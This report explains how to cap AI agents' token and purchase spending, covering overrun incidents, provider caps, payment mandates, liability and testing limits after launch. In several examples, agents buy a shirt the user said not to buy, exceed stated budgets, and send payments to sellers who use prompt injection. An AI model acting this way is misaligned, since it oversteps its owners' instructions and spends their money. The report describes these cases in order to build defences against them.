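*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, which users of 21 software projects posted on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. The most expensive involved about $2,150 of unintended spending. In a wider set of 110 entries, which also includes requests for missing budget features, the largest group concerned retry loops, where an agent keeps repeating a step that fails. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but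 not how common they are.

The press has reported larger bills. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) reports that an accounting agent at a financial firm hit a corrupted value and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. The case, which did not involve an attacker, comes from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant.

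In another case, from May 2026, an agent scanning a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and its operator received a bill for $6,531 after 24 hours. AWS later reduced it to $1,894. Cross (2026) estimates in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

A prepaid balance can limit how much an agent wastes, but only if it does not refill automatically. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, found that his agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend, according to *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had set the balance to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026).

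Ordinary use can also exhaust a budget. TechCrunch's *The token bill comes due* (2026) reports that Uber had used up its 2026 AI coding budget by April, and that a Priceline employee said renewing a contract for the coding tool Cursor would cost four to five times as much. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, with exceptions on request. That figure comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by 江瀚视野 (2026) in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also restricting staff use by June, a year after some firms had ranked employees by how many tokens they used.

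Uber's total AI spending has stayed level since April, while its weekly agent requests have grown 9.4-fold since February. The caps may have helped, but Uber also sent small tasks to cheaper models and showed engineers the running cost of each session, so it's unclear how much the caps contributed.

Some companies see less need for limits. The founder who described the $10,000 mistake reports that the heaviest users mostly stay below about $1,000 a week. He or she considers $5,000 a month acceptable for an engineer who earns $200,000 or more a year. That approach is reasonable for people who watch their own spending, but an unattended agent can spend that much before anyone checks.

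### Alerts, soft limits and caps

An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a certain amount, but doesn't stop the agent. A soft limit is a target that the agent can exceed, perhaps after its software switches to a cheaper model. Only a cap is a hard limit, because it blocks further work.

A product's name does not always show whether a limit will stop spending. OpenAI used to offer a "monthly budget" for projects, but it was a soft limit that let requests continue after a project exceeded it, according to company wording quoted in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI now also offers enforced caps.

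The table below compares the main tools. It draws on OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the AWS Budgets guide and Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets.

| Tool | What happens at the limit | How late it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Refuses further requests | Not instant; spending can slightly exceed the limit |
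| Anthropic gateway limit, per developer | Refuses further requests | On the next request after the developer passes the limit |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses new use of one service in one project | Not instant; the customer pays for any excess |
| AWS Budgets | Notifies; can also apply a rule that blocks new resources | Data updates up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart |
| Azure budgets | Notifies only | Data is typically 8–24 hours old, and Azure checks it every 24 hours |

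Anthropic also lets customers set a spend limit for their whole organisation or one workspace, and refuses requests once usage reaches that limit, according to its *Rate limits* page.

These delays matter because an agent in a loop can spend money quickly. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay for project caps in AI Studio at about ten minutes. The accounting agent was spending over $800 a minute, so a cap with that delay could have let through more than $8,000, though it would have prevented most of the loss. An AWS or Azure budget might not have registered any of the spending until hours after the whole $50,000 was gone.

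Companies should plan for some gaps in Google Cloud's caps. The caps cover four services, including the Gemini API, and do not stop charges for storage or for machines that are already running. They also reset at the start of each month, so a loop that a cap stopped on the 28th could resume on the 1st if nobody has fixed it. If someone lifts a cap by hand, it will not work again that month unless they also raise the amount.

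Azure customers can stop an agent's spending by placing a gateway between the agent and the model to enforce a token limit, as described in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026). The gateway can act sooner than a budget because it counts tokens as calls pass through it, while a budget relies on billing data that arrives later.

### Reserving money before each call

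A cap that waits for the bill will always be late. To stop an agent before it overspends, software has to set money aside for each call in advance:

1. It works out the most the call could cost, from the number of input tokens and the maximum output the call allows.
2. In a single operation, it checks that the balance covers that amount and subtracts it. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call.
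3. It sends the call to the provider.
4. When the provider reports the actual usage, it charges the actual cost and returns the rest to the balance.

Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25 per million. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 8,000 output tokens could cost $0.50 for input and $0.20 for output, so the software reserves $0.70. A $50 budget covers 71 such calls, with $0.30 left over. If each call produces only 2,000 output tokens, it costs $0.55 and the software returns the unused $0.15 to the budget, so the agent can make 90 calls one after another.

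Sometimes the software cannot tell what a call cost, for example because the connection failed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, returns the whole reservation if the call definitely never started. If the call may have run and no better measurement is available, it charges the maximum. This can overcharge the agent's budget, but it keeps real spending from going uncounted when connections fail repeatedly.

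Checking the balance without reserving money fails when agents work in parallel. Suppose a team has $5 left and ten agents each start a $5 task at the same moment. Each check shows $5 available, so all ten tasks run and the team spends $50. If the software reserves the money as it checks, it allows one task and refuses the other nine.

Khan reproduced this problem in an experiment. Agents that shared a budget without locking it overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions that handled the shared budget properly never did. One of those used an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent change the balance at a time. Simple software can therefore be enough, but a company needs to test its cap with several agents running at once.

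Anthropic's gateway blocks a developer only after spending has passed the limit, so a large call, or several running at once, can exceed it. An extra dollar or two hardly matters for a developer with a $500 monthly limit, but it could matter when hundreds of agents share a small budget.

Reserving money based on cautious estimates ties up funds the agent could otherwise use. Khan's default method set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, which could make software refuse calls that the agent could easily afford. Counting tokens more exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

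The estimate can also be too low because some reasoning models produce hidden text that the provider charges for but the maximum output setting does not limit. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on reasoning and treating the reservation as a second layer.

The same method works for tools. The software can reserve the fee before the agent runs a paid search. Before the agent rents a machine, the software can reserve the hourly price times the maximum rental time, and schedule the machine to shut down when that time is up.

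### Limits for tasks, agents, teams and months

A single monthly cap limits a company's total spending, but one agent stuck in a loop on the 2nd could use up the month's money and leave every other agent without any until the next month. A company can avoid this by also capping each task, agent and team. The task cap stops a loop early, the agent cap keeps one agent from using up its team's budget, and the team cap keeps one team from spending another's.

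A call should go ahead only if it fits within every cap that applies to it. *Agent libOS* does this by charging each agent's use to that agent, the agent that started it, and so on up the chain. Otherwise, an agent that had reached its cap could start five helpers, each with a fresh budget.

Providers' own tools cover some of these levels. Anthropic lets customers set limits for an organisation, a workspace or a user, by day, week or month. OpenAI has monthly limits for organisations and projects. Its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists monthly limits for individual API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach OpenAI's models. A company that gives each agent its own key can therefore cap each agent's monthly spending. To cap spending on a single task, it would probably have to track that spending itself.

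### What should happen at the cap

The agent's software needs to detect when it has reached a cap. OpenAI returns error 429 both when requests arrive too quickly and when the money has run out. Waiting and retrying fixes the first problem but not the second, so software that retries after every 429 could keep a stopped agent sending failed requests all month.

The software should then save the agent's work, including a list of actions already taken, so that someone can resume the task without repeating them. If the purchasing agent stopped after placing an order but before recording it, it could order the same goods again when restarted. Ordinary software should do the saving without calling a model, because the agent may not have enough budget left for another call.

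Once the files are safe, the software should shut down any rented machines. It should also report to the agent's owner what the agent finished, what remains and what it spent. The owner can then raise the cap, finish the work by hand or abandon it. An alert at around 80% of the cap gives the owner time to decide before anything stops.

A spending cap can do harm if it stops an agent halfway through a job. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt services that customers are using. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases could leave some in both and others in neither. For such jobs, the software should reserve enough money for the whole job before starting, or divide it into parts that are safe to stop between.

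Even when stopping an agent at its cap breaks nothing, the company may pay for unfinished work. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent try to repair 136 short programs, four times under each of several conditions. It succeeded in 73.5% of runs without a budget and 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

The cap also reduced the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. Most of the saving must have come from runs that would have failed anyway, because a quarter of the runs without a budget had continued to a safety limit of 40,000 tokens. A tight cap may therefore be good value if a person can take over the unfinished tasks. On a smaller set of programs, success rose from 63% with caps that allowed about one attempt to 82% with caps that allowed four. A company should therefore check what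 successful tasks normally cost before setting a cap.

### Whether telling an agent its budget is enough

An agent may far exceed a budget that the company states but does not enforce. Stating a budget takes only one sentence and cannot cut off a task at a bad moment. But when Nabi and colleagues also tested the 1,532-token budget without enforcing it, the agent used an average of 9,281 tokens, about six times the budget. It reached the 40,000-token ceiling in 121 of 544 runs, compared with 136 without a stated budget.

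Telling the agent its budget also didn't help when software enforced the cap. The agent succeeded in 57.9% of runs when it knew the budget and in 60.7% when the researchers added an unrelated sentence of similar length, a difference that could be chance. Adding the unrelated sentence raised the success rate by seven points over adding nothing, so without that control the researchers might have concluded that announcing the budget worked. Reporting the remaining budget at every turn made no clear difference.

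These results come from a fairly small open model working on short programs, and a stronger model may keep to a stated budget better. However, some evidence suggests that stronger models also misjudge what they will spend. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need. All five underestimated more often than they overestimated on every kind of task. In runs that eventually failed, they usually still considered success possible after using 60% of the budget.

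Their estimates were still useful. Stopping a run when the model judged the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A company could use these judgements to end hopeless tasks early, and a cap to stop the many that the model recognises too late.

### The purchasing agent's computing caps

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 15 steps to place an order, adding 2,000 tokens to its history and producing 800 tokens of output at each step. At the prices above and without caching, an order costs $1.20 for input and $0.30 for output. At 40 orders a day, computing costs $60 a day, or $1,260 in a month with 21 working days.

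| Cap | Normal cost | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | $1.50 | $5 | The agent drops the order, and a buyer finishes it |
| Each day | $60 | $100 | The agent stops until the next working day, and buyers place urgent orders |
| Each month | $1,260 | $1,600 | The model provider refuses further calls until the head of purchasing raises the limit |

The company's own software enforces the per-order and daily caps by reserving money. The provider enforces the monthly cap, so it still works if the company's spending counter breaks. If the agent gets stuck on an order, the $5 per-order cap stops it before its 30th step, whereas 200 steps would cost about $205. If a fault affects every order, the agent reaches the daily cap after 20 orders, and the buyers have to place the other 20 by hand.

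## Capping what an agent spends on purchases

The purchasing agent spends about $60 a day on computing and $6,000 a day on supplies, so a fault in its ordering could cost far more than one that only wastes tokens. Purchases are also harder to cap because the agent orders from many suppliers, while its computing bill comes from one model provider. A cap on purchases works only if it covers every way the agent can pay those suppliers.

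### Where the cap can sit

The simplest cap is a prepaid balance. If the company puts $9,000 in an account with no overdraft or automatic top-up, the agent cannot pay out more than that, even if every other control fails. But a prepaid balance doesn't restrict what the agent buys, so the agent could spend it on gift cards instead of toner, and someone has to keep refilling the account.

A payment card can also restrict where the agent spends. The payments company Stripe lets a business give each agent its own virtual card, with a spending limit and controls on the type of merchant (*Issuing for agents*). Stripe also offers single-use cards, whose numbers are useless to a thief after the purchase. Visa has rules for commercial cards that block whole categories of merchant, such as car rental firms. These categories are crude, because an agent whose card works only at office-supply shops can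 still buy gift cards if the shop sells them.

According to Stripe's *Spending controls*, a new card with no limit set gets a default limit of $500 a day, which would stop the purchasing agent after three average orders. The limit resets at midnight UTC, which is 4 p.m. in Los Angeles in winter, so an agent there could spend one day's limit just before 4 p.m. and the next day's just after. Stripe's totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that orders every 10 seconds might get about three orders past the limit.

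A signed mandate is a digital document that states what an agent may buy, from whom and for how much. The user signs it, and the firms that handle the payment check each purchase against it. A programmable wallet, which often holds digital currency, has such rules built into its software, which will not sign a payment that breaks them.

Some products rely on approval instead of a cap. When Stripe published *Giving agents the ability to pay*, people using its Link wallet had to approve every request from an agent. Stripe was planning to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could buy without approval.

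A cap that applies only when the agent pays may come too late. If a supplier ships first and invoices later, the company owes the money before the agent pays. The ordering system should therefore reserve the money for each order when the agent places it, as the company's software does for each model call.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open rules for purchases by agents, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, now hosts the protocol's standardisation work, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

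AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the credential provider (the firm that supplies the payment details), the payment network and the merchant's payment processor. Both mandates start out "open", which means they set limits but don't name a particular purchase. The agent adds a "closed" version of each once it has a cart.

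The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is a $199 purchase under a $200 limit. With the user absent, it would go through these steps, which follow AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The user gives the shopping agent a task. The agent drafts the open mandates, which in this case allow up to $200 at one named merchant and expire after an hour.
2. A trusted screen outside the agent shows these limits to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen's software signs the mandates and ties them to this agent's digital key, so that another agent can't use them.
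3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it to fix the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for the $199 cart. They contain codes computed from the cart and the open mandates, so any later change to either would show.
5. The credential provider checks the price and the merchant against the user's limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks them against the cart and the user's conditions, then starts the payment.
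7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. The agent and the other firms then get signed receipts.

If the cart had cost $210, the credential provider would have refused it at step 5. The merchant can also ask the user to come back and approve the final cart, for example when the request did not name a specific product.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all the checking and bars language models from the trusted screen. A planted message therefore can't persuade the credential provider to raise the limit. But the agent drafts the limits, and a user who wants shoes for under $100 may approve a $1,000 mandate without looking closely. One company may also play several or all of the roles, which leaves fewer independent checks.

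For repeated purchases, AP2 offers a budget that caps total spending over the life of a mandate. The budget does not reset, so to cap daily spending, the purchasing agent would need a new mandate each day or a new type of limit, which AP2 allows developers to define. The limit on a single payment must be given in cents, but the sample budget of 1000.00 appears to be in dollars. Someone who entered a $9,000 budget as 900000 might therefore allow the agent to spend $900,000. A test order just above the intended cap would reveal the mistake.

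AP2 also has a rule against using one open mandate for several carts, but the rule is an instruction to the shopping agent, so a company should confirm that its credential provider also detects such reuse.

### Card networks and Amazon's wallets

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires each purchase instruction to include a description, an expiry time and an amount above which the payment should fail. The agent then gives the merchant's name and the total, and receives a token that stands in for the card number. According to Visa's overview for developers, Visa also requires agents to register and checks an agent's digital signature when the agent requests the token.

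The user's instruction does not have to name a preferred merchant or a quantity. In the guide's sample request, the limit is $10,000, the merchant's name is blank and the description is just "description". These are obviously placeholders, but they show that an instruction can include every required field and still restrict the agent very little.

*Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes Mastercard's version, which also registers agents and gives them tokens with limits on individual transactions. Retailers can receive the contents of the basket, the limits and how long the limits are valid, or they can simply let a registered agent fill in their existing checkout form. Card tokens may therefore work in many shops sooner than AP2, which needs merchants to sign carts and check mandates, but AP2 produces better evidence of what the user agreed to.

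Amazon's service is mainly for agents that buy data, software services and online content in small amounts. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (18 August 2026) lists wallets from Coinbase and Stripe's Privy. The purchasing agent could use one of these wallets to pay for price data, but probably not for toner.

Each payment happens in a session that has an expiry time and, if the developer sets one, a budget. The sample in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes, and AWS denies further payments once the session reaches either limit. For services that charge by use, the agent can agree to a maximum price instead of a fixed one, according to The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*.

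*Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, an AWS article from the preview period reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, explains that the service checks the budget before it signs a payment and returns the money to the budget if the signing fails. The user puts money in the wallet and separately gives the agent permission to spend it. AWS separates access rights so that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. A company can apply the same rule with any payment system.

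| Control | What it limits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe card | Amount per period, type of merchant | Totals can lag by up to 30 seconds |
| AP2 mandate | Amount, merchants, total budget, expiry | The budget does not reset each day |
| Visa instruction | Amount, expiry | Naming a merchant is optional |
| AWS session | Total spending and time in one session | Each new session can have a new budget |

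AWS's session budgets don't limit total spending across sessions. Software that opened 50 sessions a day, each with a $100 budget, could spend $5,000 a day. The wallet's balance limits the total, provided nobody keeps much more money in it than the agent needs.

### A cap declared before each run

When spending is predictable, a company can set a new cap for each job. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does this with the agent that runs its monthly payroll, according to its case study in IMDA's framework. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that limits expense claims and caps the combined bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin.

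Every action then passes through a secure area of the computer's hardware, which blocks anything the credential doesn't allow and logs the attempt. Salaries and bank details stay in that area, and the agent works with reference numbers instead, so a planted message can't make it reveal what anyone earns.

If base salaries totaled $500,000 and the margin were 3%, the agent could transfer at most $515,000, even if the account held millions. The ceiling alone would not catch a run that overpaid one employee and underpaid another. Terminal 3 does not report how many errors its checks have stopped or missed.

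The same method suits a one-off job such as fitting out a new office. The head of purchasing could ask for a higher cap that expires when the job ends, so nobody has to remember to lower it.

### The purchasing agent's cap

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent place a $500 order every 10 seconds. Orders of up to $500 need no approval, so the agent could commit $180,000 an hour if it spread the orders across enough suppliers to stay below the per-supplier approval threshold.

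A cap of $9,000 over a rolling 24 hours stops the loop after 18 orders, or about three minutes. If the agent has already spent its usual $6,000 that day, the cap stops the loop after six orders.

A cap that resets at midnight is weaker than the rolling cap. The loop could commit $9,000 just before midnight and another $9,000 just after, or $18,000 in about six minutes. After midnight, the rolling cap would still count the first $9,000.

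Even a rolling cap lets the agent spend again once its earlier orders are more than 24 hours old. If the loop started at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent could commit $9,000 on each of three evenings, or $27,000 in total. A calendar-day cap would allow up to $36,000, because the period includes parts of four days.

The agent's permissions already limit ordering to office hours. But that rule could fail, and even if it worked, a loop that reached the cap late on Friday could start again on Monday morning. Once the agent reaches the cap, the company should therefore keep it stopped until a person has found the cause and restarted it. That would limit the loss over the weekend to $9,000.

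The cap also has to leave room for ordinary purchases. Suppose the value of an order has a standard deviation, a measure of how much orders vary, of $130. If the orders are independent, the standard deviation of a day's total is:

$130 × √40 ≈ $822

The $9,000 cap is $3,000 above an average day's spending, or about 3.6 standard deviations. If daily totals follow a bell curve, ordinary orders would exceed the cap on about one working day in 7,600, or about once every 30 years. The table compares the $9,000 cap with a lower and a higher one.

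| Rolling 24-hour cap | $500 orders before a loop stops | Expected false stops | Most a loop could commit from Friday evening to Monday morning if it restarts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 15 | About 9 a year | $22,500 |
| $9,000 | 18 | About 1 in 30 years | $27,000 |
| $12,000 | 24 | Practically none | $36,000 |

The figures underestimate false stops because real orders are not independent. Several departments may restock in the same week, and a price rise can affect many orders at once. Sixty average orders in a day, instead of 40, would use up the whole $9,000. Before setting the cap, the company should test it on a year of past orders and count how often it would have stopped the agent.

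Even so, $9,000 looks like a sensible starting point. The lower cap would interrupt ordinary work every few weeks, and the higher one would add $3,000 to the possible loss without preventing many false stops. The actual loss would usually be smaller than the cap, because the company can cancel most orders within 24 hours.

A second cap of $1,000 per order would be just above the largest routine order. It would block a $6,960 order for toner that should have cost $696, even if a buyer in a hurry approved it.

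### What a cap lets through

A cap permits any bad purchase that costs less than the limit. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, and almost any cap would allow a purchase that small.

The error can happen because the user gave the agent access to a shopping account weeks earlier, and that access still allows purchases. The retailer never learns about the new instruction. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider sign a record of the limits for each task, which the retailer would check before it accepted an order. AP2 could also prevent the purchase, because the agent would have no payment mandate to show. That works only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a card saved in the user's shopping account.

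Five agents with a $9,000 cap each can commit $45,000 in a day, so the company also needs a cap on their combined spending. A single agent needs an overall cap too if each supplier has its own budget, because adding a supplier raises the total without anyone changing an amount. Dakota, a payments vendor, requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee to a mandate that budgets for each payee separately.

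A contract can also cost more than the first payment. If the agent signs a three-year contract at $50 a month, it commits $1,800, but a cap that counts only payments will include just $50 in the first month. The ordering system should count the full commitment or refuse subscriptions. Some losses have little to do with price. A wrong $40 part could stop a machine for a day, and a cheap software licence could give a supplier access to confidential data.

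Agents can also lose money in ways that a purchase cap doesn't prevent. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A purchase cap could have limited the number of cubes it bought, but not the discounts. An agent that sells things also needs a minimum price, such as the cost of the item.

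Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had largely stopped the shop's losses. It credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Better models may therefore need their caps less often, but a company still has to plan for occasional failures.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, is a simulated market in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. When some sellers used prompt injection, GPT-4o sent all its payments to them, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks. The agents also tended to accept the first offer, even when a better one was available. Those models are now old and the money was not real. Still, a cap would only have limited how much the dishonest sellers received, but a list of approved suppliers could have kept them from receiving anything.

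### Who bears the loss

In the United States, who pays for a consumer's unwanted purchase can depend on whether the payment counts as authorised. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority". Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues write in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that it is unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account authorises its payments. The regulation also leaves open what happens if the agent then disobeys the consumer.

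A bank could cite Regulation E, which generally treats a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave a card or code to the person who made it, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The consumer could reply that software is not a person, and that an instruction not to buy gave it no authority to pay. The bank's argument seems stronger if the consumer handed over card details without setting limits, while the consumer's seems stronger if a signed mandate shows that the payment broke a limit.

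Mandates would help to establish what happened, but Klungness and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested this kind of evidence in court. AP2 sets out how to verify the records in a dispute, but not how to resolve the dispute or how long each firm must keep its records. Visa's passkeys let a customer confirm a payment with a device. This can make the payment eligible for a "liability shift", which typically moves the cost of fraud from the merchant to the card issuer. The shift does not clearly cover cases where a genuine customer's agent bought the wrong thing.

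The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. Luitel objects that it would not expressly require evidence linking the records of the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service. In the shirt example, all three could have accurate records and still be unable to show whether the user had authorised the purchase.

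The law can also discourage vendors from offering strong controls. A platform that can pause or redirect its customers' payments may need a money-transmitter licence in every state where it operates, while one that only passes on instructions probably does not. A company that caps its own agent's spending from its own account should not have this problem, because it is not moving anyone else's money.

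Regulation E protects consumers, so the company with the purchasing agent could not rely on it. The company would probably have to pay for any bad order it couldn't cancel. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the company. The company would have a hard time denying responsibility for an order placed through its own account and ordering system.

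The company can settle some of these questions in its contracts. It could ask its main suppliers to accept any cancellation within 24 hours and to treat an unusually large order as unconfirmed until a buyer replies. It could also ask the vendor of its payment software to cover any spending above the cap that the software fails to block.

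## Checking and changing tiers and limits after launch

The purchasing agent's launch approval lasts 12 months, or until the company changes the agent's model, tools or caps. Events outside the company's control, such as a vendor updating the model or fraudsters discovering the purchasing mailbox, can also make the agent's tier and limits wrong. The company should decide in advance which events trigger a review of the tier, and keep testing the limits between reviews.

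### Events that reopen a classification

IMDA recommends that the depth of a review depend on the change. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, a new model or more autonomy may need a full governance review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately. A company's own list might look like this:

| Event | Why the old tier or limits may be wrong | What to recheck |
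|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent may behave differently with the same tools | The launch tests, including planted messages |
| New tool | The agent can do things that nobody rated | Tier, permissions and caps |
| Wider data access | A leak could do more harm | Tier and outgoing channels |
| More users | More people can misuse the agent or suffer from its mistakes | Tier, and whose authority the agent uses |
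| Merger of agents | Together they may do what neither could alone | Tier of the combined system, and its total cap |
| Incident | Someone underestimated a risk, or a control failed | Tier, the control, and similar agents |
| New owner | The new owner may lack the authority to stop the agent | The stop test |

Switching to a better model still calls for new tests, because some aspects of reliability may have barely improved. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), newer models have become noticeably safer and better at judging their own accuracy, but only slightly more consistent.

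New users can raise risk as much as new technology can. Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents for its own staff. It judged its first agent for outsiders to be riskier, so it gave that agent a specially selected dataset and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent received them.

Small changes that raise a project's risk tier are the easiest to miss. Suppose an assistant drafts replies to customers for an employee to send, and the team later lets the assistant send them itself to save time. The model, the data and the customers stay the same, and the change may take only a few lines of code. But Hsu and colleagues class drafting as fully reversible and messages to outsiders as hard to reverse. Under the TrustX method, a drafting assistant with no score above 2 is medium-risk. Sending messages outside the company would raise its score for data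 egress paths to 3, making it high-risk.

A team that sees a new tool as a minor feature won't think to report it. The company can catch the change by having the gateway block any new tool until someone updates the register. Hsu and colleagues also suggest letting an agent's profile lapse after a set number of days unless someone revalidates it, which would cover changes nobody noticed.

### Testing that the limits still work

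A broken spending cap looks the same as a working one until the agent tries to overspend. The company should therefore keep testing whether its limits block forbidden actions, mostly in a copy of the system with invented suppliers and no real money.

Testers should try each forbidden action both by asking the agent to do it and by sending the same request directly to the gateway with the agent's credentials. If they only ask the agent and the model declines, they won't learn whether the software would have stopped the action.

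The consultancy Knovel tested data access at the property company City Developments Limited with seven user accounts across four business areas. It logged in as users with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions, such as one about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. A company could make a similar test grid of its agents and their forbidden actions.

To test the purchasing agent's $9,000 cap, the team could place $8,900 of orders in the test copy and then try to spend another $150. The team should also send several orders at once and try again just after midnight. The copy's settings may differ from the live ones, so the finance director could briefly lower the live cap to $100 on an afternoon when the agent has already spent more than that. If the next order goes through, the live cap isn't working, and the company has risked only one routine order.

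The shutdown test should measure the time from the start of a fault to the agent's last action. At launch, a buyer needed two minutes to revoke the agent's access. An agent placing a $500 order every 10 seconds could commit $6,000 in that time, and more if the buyer was slow to notice the alert.

The team can test what happens when the approver is absent by submitting a $696 order and telling the buyer not to answer. The request should expire at 4 p.m., and the agent should not resubmit it as two smaller orders. Hsu and colleagues would also measure how long it takes someone to acknowledge a request for help, how long it takes before that person is actually in control, and what the agent does while it waits.

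One successful run proves little, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends repeating each test several times and, for rules about safety and authority, requiring every run to pass. An agent that obeys a rule 95% of the time would pass ten runs in a row only about 60% of the time. The same method turns each real incident into a permanent test. If a supplier's email tricks the agent into ordering 500 toner cartridges, the team should replay that email before each later change goes live.

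IMDA recommends regular audits but leaves the interval to each organisation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often if the system affects many people, its environment changes quickly or it is in Level III or IV. A company could start with this schedule and add a check after any event in the first table:

| Tier | Recheck the tier | Test the limits | Who does it |
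|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Every year | Every year | The owner; the office that runs the register checks one system in ten |
| Middle | Every six months | Every six months | The project team; someone outside it reads the results |
| High | Every three months | Automatic tests every week; shutdown and absence rehearsals every three months | Internal audit or security staff |

Low-tier agents may still need more frequent checks of their actual work, such as the audits that Dayos runs every two weeks.

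### How much a clean record proves

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, through evidence of competence and a person's recorded consent. The agent can never promote itself, and the system automatically reduces its autonomy if its work gets worse. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks. These agents must perform well on every measure for a minimum period before they gain autonomy, and the system automatically demotes an agent that fails too often at one type of incident. It makes sense to loosen limits slowly and tighten them quickly, because an unnecessary restriction usually wastes only some staff time.

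The length of the record matters too. If an agent gets a share *p* of its orders wrong, and the orders are independent, the chance of *n* correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in more than 30 patients. The table uses the exact formula, which also works for shorter records.

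| Correct orders in a row | Highest error rate still plausible | Working days at 40 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Less than 1 |
| 59 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 |

After 300 correct orders, the agent could therefore still be getting 1% wrong, or about two a week. 1% isn't necessarily the most likely rate, but an agent with that error rate would get 300 orders in a row right about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule it out.

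The bound also assumes that the team chose the 300 orders in advance. If the team waits for a good run, even a poor agent will eventually produce one. An agent that gets 1% of its orders wrong would take about 1,940 orders on average, or ten weeks, to get 300 right in a row, by a formula in Taneja and Weber (2026), *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. The company should therefore start counting on an agreed date and include every error since then.

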